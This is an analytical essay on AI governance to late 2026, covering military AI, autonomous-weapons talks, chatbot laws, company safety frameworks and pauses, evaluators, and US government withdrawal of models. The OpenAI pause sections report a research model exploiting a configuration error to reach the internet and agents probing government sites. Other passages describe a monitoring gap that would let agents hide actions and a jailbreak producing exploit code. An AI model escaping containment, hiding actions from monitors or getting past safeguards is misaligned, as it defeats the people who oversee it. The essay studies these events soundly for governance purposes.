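None of the EU's bans applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on those uses depend largely on agreements between states. In November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use ...". Biden's national security adviser said in the *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is a political commitment without inspections, and it covers the decision to launch but not the warnings that lead to it. The commitment would still be met if a president had ten minutes to decide how to respond to an AI system's report of incoming missiles.

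An understanding between Donald Trump and Xi in November 2026 is broader but vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

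Talks on autonomous weapons have produced much more detail but no binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessive or indiscriminate. The *Rolling Text* (2025) from the treaty's group of government experts (CCW GGE on LAWS) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters in advance doesn't count as intervening.

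At the experts' final session in 2026, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A manufacturer therefore could not escape it by calling an attack drone a surveillance drone. The EU's rule for image generators, by contrast, considers purpose and safeguards as well as ability. The chair also said that officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves. If they specify only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to hit, the definition covers it.

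In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, welcomed much of the experts' draft. It praised the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and the rules on human control and realistic testing. But the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and it no longer included a provision limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carried troops in the morning but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become civilian before the strike.

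The experts adopted their report by consensus in September 2026 but did not all agree on what it meant. Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. On that reading, the report would commit states to little beyond the laws of war they already accept.

In November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had wanted to start negotiating rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The experts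 may still recommend a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

States that want a ban could negotiate a separate treaty without the objectors, but it would not bind the countries that lead in developing these weapons. Delay is also risky. Campaigners say drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) includes a warning that such systems could become entrenched in military practice, much as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. Companies can try to set their own limits, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a rival may accept the work.

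### Therapy and companionship

Illinois has come close to Weizenbaum's position on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for administrative work. If the client consents in writing, the therapist may also use it for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. But the therapist may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make independent decisions about treatment or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

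The law has no exception for an AI therapist that works well. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that adults who used a chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages, and a waiting list is a low standard, so the trial does not show that AI can replace a therapist. But many people who can't afford therapy can only choose between a chatbot and nothing, and for them the ban may remove the better option.

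The ban may also move these conversations elsewhere. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a general-purpose assistant that never advertises therapy may escape the ban even if it spends an hour each night discussing a user's depression. A company that builds a specialised product, tests it with clinicians and honestly calls it therapy faces more legal risk.

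California allows companion chatbots, which offer users friendship or romance, under certain conditions. Under Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the companion is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that it would amount to a total ban for minors.

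The California law's rules for minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor. A company that never checks ages will know of few minors, but reliable checks would require adults to prove their age too and give up some privacy. The law's definition of a companion chatbot also excludes customer service bots and video game characters that discuss only the game. These exclusions are sensible, but they give developers a reason to describe a companion chatbot as something else.

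### Permission by stages

Utah has taken an approach closer to Moor's, where an AI's permissions depend on its record. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and supervision loosens in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

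Each stage protects patients less directly than the one before. Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, but later review can only correct it. Reviewing a weekly sample mainly reveals patterns and will miss many individual mistakes.

The number of patients also limits what the doctors can learn. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 1,000. The chance that no such mistake occurs is about 90% over the first 100 patients (0.999¹⁰⁰) and still about 61% over the first 500. Even if the doctors catch every serious mistake, finding none in 500 patients would only make them reasonably certain that the rate is below about 6 in 1,000.

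That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious or permanent damage, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The short list therefore protects patients as much as the doctors' checks do, because it limits the harm an undetected mistake can do. A state that extended the scheme to riskier drugs would need more patients at each stage. It could also require the AI to stay below a set error rate before supervision loosens, which would make the scheme more like the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

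### Caps on the autonomy of agents

Lists of tasks work less well for AI agents, because a single agent may book flights, write code and answer email. Some researchers would therefore limit how independently an agent works. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose different limits for different industries and an absolute ceiling to prevent large-scale harm. They would measure an agent's "agency" by how rigidly it keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. A very capable system could then have low agency in a sensitive job.

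Boddy and Joseph's method would measure these traits inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, h, as it runs. Researchers would train simple statistical tools called probes on scenarios that involve, for instance, more or less persistence, to find a direction v in the numbers that corresponds to the trait. They could then shift the model along that direction by replacing h with h + αv. Another probe would measure the trait's current level, and a controller would adjust α until the measurement matched a target between −1 and 1. A regulator might set a maximum for each trait. Boddy and Joseph think this would be harder for a deceptive model to evade than a test of its outward behaviour.

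The proposal has not yet been tested, and a regulator would need to know that the same setting produces similar behaviour in different models. The program around a model also matters, because a model that gives up easily can still be part of a very persistent agent if the program restarts it every time it stops.

Other researchers measure autonomy from outside the model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, the agent consults an approver only at certain points, and an observer can do little more than watch and stop the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon and colleagues inspect the code that runs an agent and score what the agent can affect and how much oversight it has. Inspectors can do this before the agent runs,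 but they can't tell from the code how carefully people will supervise it.

Suppose a regulator allows an AI agent to pay insurance claims only if a person approves each payment. If the agent sends a clerk 400 claims in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each. Inspectors would find that the code requires the clerk's approval, but the clerk might approve almost every claim without reading it. The regulator could detect this by planting false claims and checking whether the clerk rejects them.

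## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

Only the developer can hold back a model before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas a clerk who approves an AI agent's payments can stop just one payment at a time. The largest developers have set out when they would hold a model back in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a company will handle the most serious risks from its models. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

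### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer networks. The company sets a capability threshold for each ability and tests whether new models have reached it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies intend to draw out a model's full ability in these tests, since a careless test could make a dangerous model look safe. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as filters against harmful requests or tighter security around its weights. Someone senior then decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and if they aren't, the company should halt.

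The table compares three companies' frameworks. For Google DeepMind, it describes the September 2025 version, which relies on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

| Company | What triggers a halt | Who decides | If competitors carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing automatic; the company weighs the risks and publishes reports on them | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 version | The company may carry on too |
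| OpenAI | At "High" ability, no deployment without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", no further development without them | The company's leadership, with oversight by a board committee | The company may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a threshold and has no adequate safety case for release | An internal governance body | The company may not adopt all of its own protocols |

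OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also gives a role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, so the group cannot stop a model on its own.

The last column may matter most because, if every company can relax its rules when a rival carries on, a single careless developer could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

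OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act. The company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law, so a regulator may have no power to enforce those stricter parts.

### What Anthropic changed in its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards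 kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own. It relies instead on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do by itself, and puts the commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Anthropic can still pause, but the decision is now largely a matter of judgement.

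*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the new version's lead author, defended the change. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post was unconvinced, because Anthropic's employees had told the commenter that the policy would change as they learned more, which is very different from following it only if everyone else does.

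The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also regretted the loss of hard commitments but preferred an open retreat to a promise the company would quietly break later. A reasonable argument for the retreat is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But a promise to pause is most useful when the company has the most to lose by stopping, which is when competitors are catching up.

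### OpenAI's pauses

Soon after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted the work job by job. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to deploy.

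Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons. Some of Astra's training and testing continued during the pause under the strictest security rules, while many other Astra jobs waited for engineers to move them to safer systems.

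OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended. It wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first, but did not say how much would be enough. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving figures for them, though it estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

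The new monitoring gave ordinary staff a clear power to stop an activity. Automated systems inspect what a model does and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without having to prove that the model is dangerous or persuade the chief executive. This rule covers only the particular activity, and more senior people make decisions about a whole model.

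According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI was changing its rules just as one of its models seemed to have reached the framework's highest threshold, though the old text may well have needed an update.

The second pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report of 27 September, said the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on 25 September,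 so outsiders could not have told from the news when the pause began.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It cut frontier training off from the internet, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had acted without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards.

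Staff also helped stop a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cites that model as one it held back to meet its safety standards. It says every model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release.

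### Anthropic's delays

A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said it did not have to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. However, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year.

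On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the time to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. According to The National, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

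Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay could use up about half of that lead. He estimates that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them. These are upper estimates, since Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

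Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, says the hold covers some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause.

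Anthropic's 14-day wait applies each time it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Researchers may still use the model for safety, security and alignment research during the wait, once the company has cleared it for internal use. The wait ends after 14 days unless Anthropic extends it, and no other condition has to be met. The more the new model would have sped up research, the more the wait slows Anthropic down. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, and such research can also improve capabilities. For instance, a better method for finding a model's mistakes could also make the model more capable.

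Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the training delay because they never saw the original schedule and won't see the new run begin. Careful investors already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October, before its stock market debut. The essay accepts the filing as some evidence of a real delay, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 8% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but a major index was adding the stock at the same time, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

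### What embedded evaluators can do

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026. He said the company's own risk reports were not enough because, although they run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator can look for what the reports leave out.

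OpenAI has signed safety agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations may see source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the staff responsible.

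Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given assessors the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. They have good reason to protect it, since an assessor may work with several competitors. But each restriction also gives a company a way to hide an embarrassing problem.

Evaluators can't stop a model, but when they disagree with a company, they can raise the matter inside it and, within the terms of their agreement, publish their criticism. Their findings can also lead to changes. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not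 verified the fixes.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies need a supervisor instead. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, and a supervisor can move from questions to warnings and then orders if the bank's answers are unsatisfactory. The paper proposes that AI companies contribute to a shared fund that pays the supervisors. The supervisors could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. A contract could create these powers before any law did.

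A contract would be weakest when a stop threatened years of work, because the company might withdraw or move the work abroad. A power to stop can also go unused. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees talking to them openly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

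The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders would need to see the investigation's evidence and the exact rules to judge who is right. A company has good reason to protect model weights, customers' data and undisclosed security flaws, and a researcher's good intentions would not make every disclosure acceptable. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, some will say too little, even when the company wants them to speak. Written rules on what staff may share, and an outside review before firing anyone over a disclosure, would reduce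 the problem without giving employees full immunity.

The dismissals came 11 days after OpenAI halted the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout because of its researchers' concerns. Neither account connects the two events, but together they show that employees can influence a release and still lack job security. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision shouldn't depend on that decision going ahead. They compare this to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished.

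### A test for stop authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for a company's claim that someone can stop a model. The company must name a person who owns the decision and the date the arrangement took effect. It must also publish a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and show that someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation. If no one has, the company can still give a valid answer by admitting it.

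The table applies this test to the limits that the companies announced.

| Limit | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI as a company | Announced on 18 August, without start and end dates | Two weeks | Used, by its own account |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI as a company | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Used, by its own account |
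| Anthropic's training delay | Amodei announced it | November to January | At least six weeks | Used, by its own account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei announced it | No fixed start | 14 days | No reported use yet |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody with power to stop a model | Not applicable | Not applicable | No stop to test |

None of these limits clearly passes. The pauses and the training delay come closest because the companies stopped work, but no outsider observed the decisions. Amodei signed his announcement, unlike many corporate statements, which name no one, but announcing a delay is different from taking responsibility for the decision to end it. The numbers are also weak evidence because the length of a pause does not show how often staff objected or whether anyone listened.

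The test can be too demanding because it requires a public name, which could expose an employee to threats or encourage whoever holds the job to choose whatever is easiest to defend. It can also be too easy to pass, since a company could meet all the requirements with a stop that applies only in absurdly extreme cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise both dangers. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in companies adopting such reviews.

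### Conflict of interest and inside knowledge

The people who can stop a model usually have strong reasons not to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in 11 months Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power, much of it years in advance. A company with such commitments needs revenue from capable new models to pay for them. OpenAI's leaders are responsible for both the company's growth and its safety, and they can overrule the advisory group.

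Insiders, however, often have the first chance to notice a problem, because a model may show dangerous behaviour during training, months before an outsider would normally see it. The concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's researchers, and the 30-minute rule for alerts would make little sense if staff had to convene an outside panel. Insiders can also fail to recognise a problem they have seen. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face incident in May, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

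Different people can decide when to stop a model and when to restart it. A stop may be needed within minutes, so it makes sense to let the staff on duty order one and to protect them when they do. A restart can usually wait for a decision from someone with less to gain from it. OpenAI itself argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An independent reviewer could decide whether those documents are good enough.

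OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts them, but each decides for itself when it has done enough to resume. An outside check on restarts would address this weakness but lengthen delays. It might also make companies slower to stop, if they feared that a cautious reviewer would extend a two-week pause to six months. A deadline for the review and a right of appeal would reduce that fear.

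## What power do governments have to block or withdraw AI?

A government can force a company to withdraw an AI model, though few governments have laws written for that purpose. The United States has no such federal law, but in June 2026 it used rules meant for exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

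After the government learned of Amazon's findings, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

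The directive gave no details of the danger. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the directive was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny a news report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to DW, the underlying worry is that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to find weaknesses in software.

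Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It argued that recalling models over such findings would, if applied generally, stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic was fighting the order and so had an incentive to play down the danger, but the government could have published its own comparisons in rebuttal. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

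The government had a reason to move quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. On the first evening, officials may not have known whether Amazon's method would work for more serious attacks.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and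 work with the government on rules for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Users abroad lost access to the models for 19 days because of a decision by a government they could not vote for. Some foreign members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme were still waiting for access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Several European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

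### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to the use of an AI model was new.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under American rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Under the bureau's own 2016 rule, a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The directive also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

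The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, but the export rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

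Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. This suggests that the bureau lacks the power to control remote access now, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

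No court decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A three-week halt can end before a court rules on it, and the government can then use the same power again.

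### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials may help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

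The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This is narrower than the bar on any such requirement that a White House official described, because it leaves powers under other laws intact. That is why the export directive could follow so soon.

The scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer does not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is not enough to find the problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration finished the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had agreed to.

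OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how much pressure a voluntary arrangement can involve. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic received its directive, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* counts around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Government testers examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

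A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but a White House official replies in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The official may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's product off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's voluntary route.

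On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a second voluntary agreement, an accord on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments may give officials better information, but they do not give the government power to stop a model.

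### Who could order a halt?

Several proposals would replace this improvisation with written rules. The table compares them with the EU's existing law.

| Proposal or law | Who decides on a halt | Evidence required | Check on the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or serious harm from unintended AI behaviour | Order must be proportionate to the danger | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
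| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Developer's own judgement | None by the government | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate in September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed outside organisations assess companies | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Court must agree first | Draft, with revisions promised in October 2026 |
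| Amodei's June 2026 plan | The government | Unacceptable risk after outside testing | Limited to four risks, with protection against favouritism | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A halt must be necessary and appropriate | Company's procedural rights and the EU courts | In force |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed triggers for government intervention. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government could step in if a model sabotaged a shutdown command, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. It could also act if unintended AI behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The government might first order the company to reduce the model's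 computing power or disable one ability, and would order a full shutdown only if the danger justified it. The company would carry out the order, and federal officials could then inspect its sites and records.

The bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and the company offers it to outside users through a hosted service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These conditions exempt small developers, but they may also exclude unreleased models such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, which had no customers or revenue. A developer that only published open weights might not be covered either, because it would not be hosting the model.

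Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States, which might ensure that companies could stop their models in an emergency. Developers would decide whether to use the mechanism, so the bill would do nothing about a company that didn't want to stop. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, while Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

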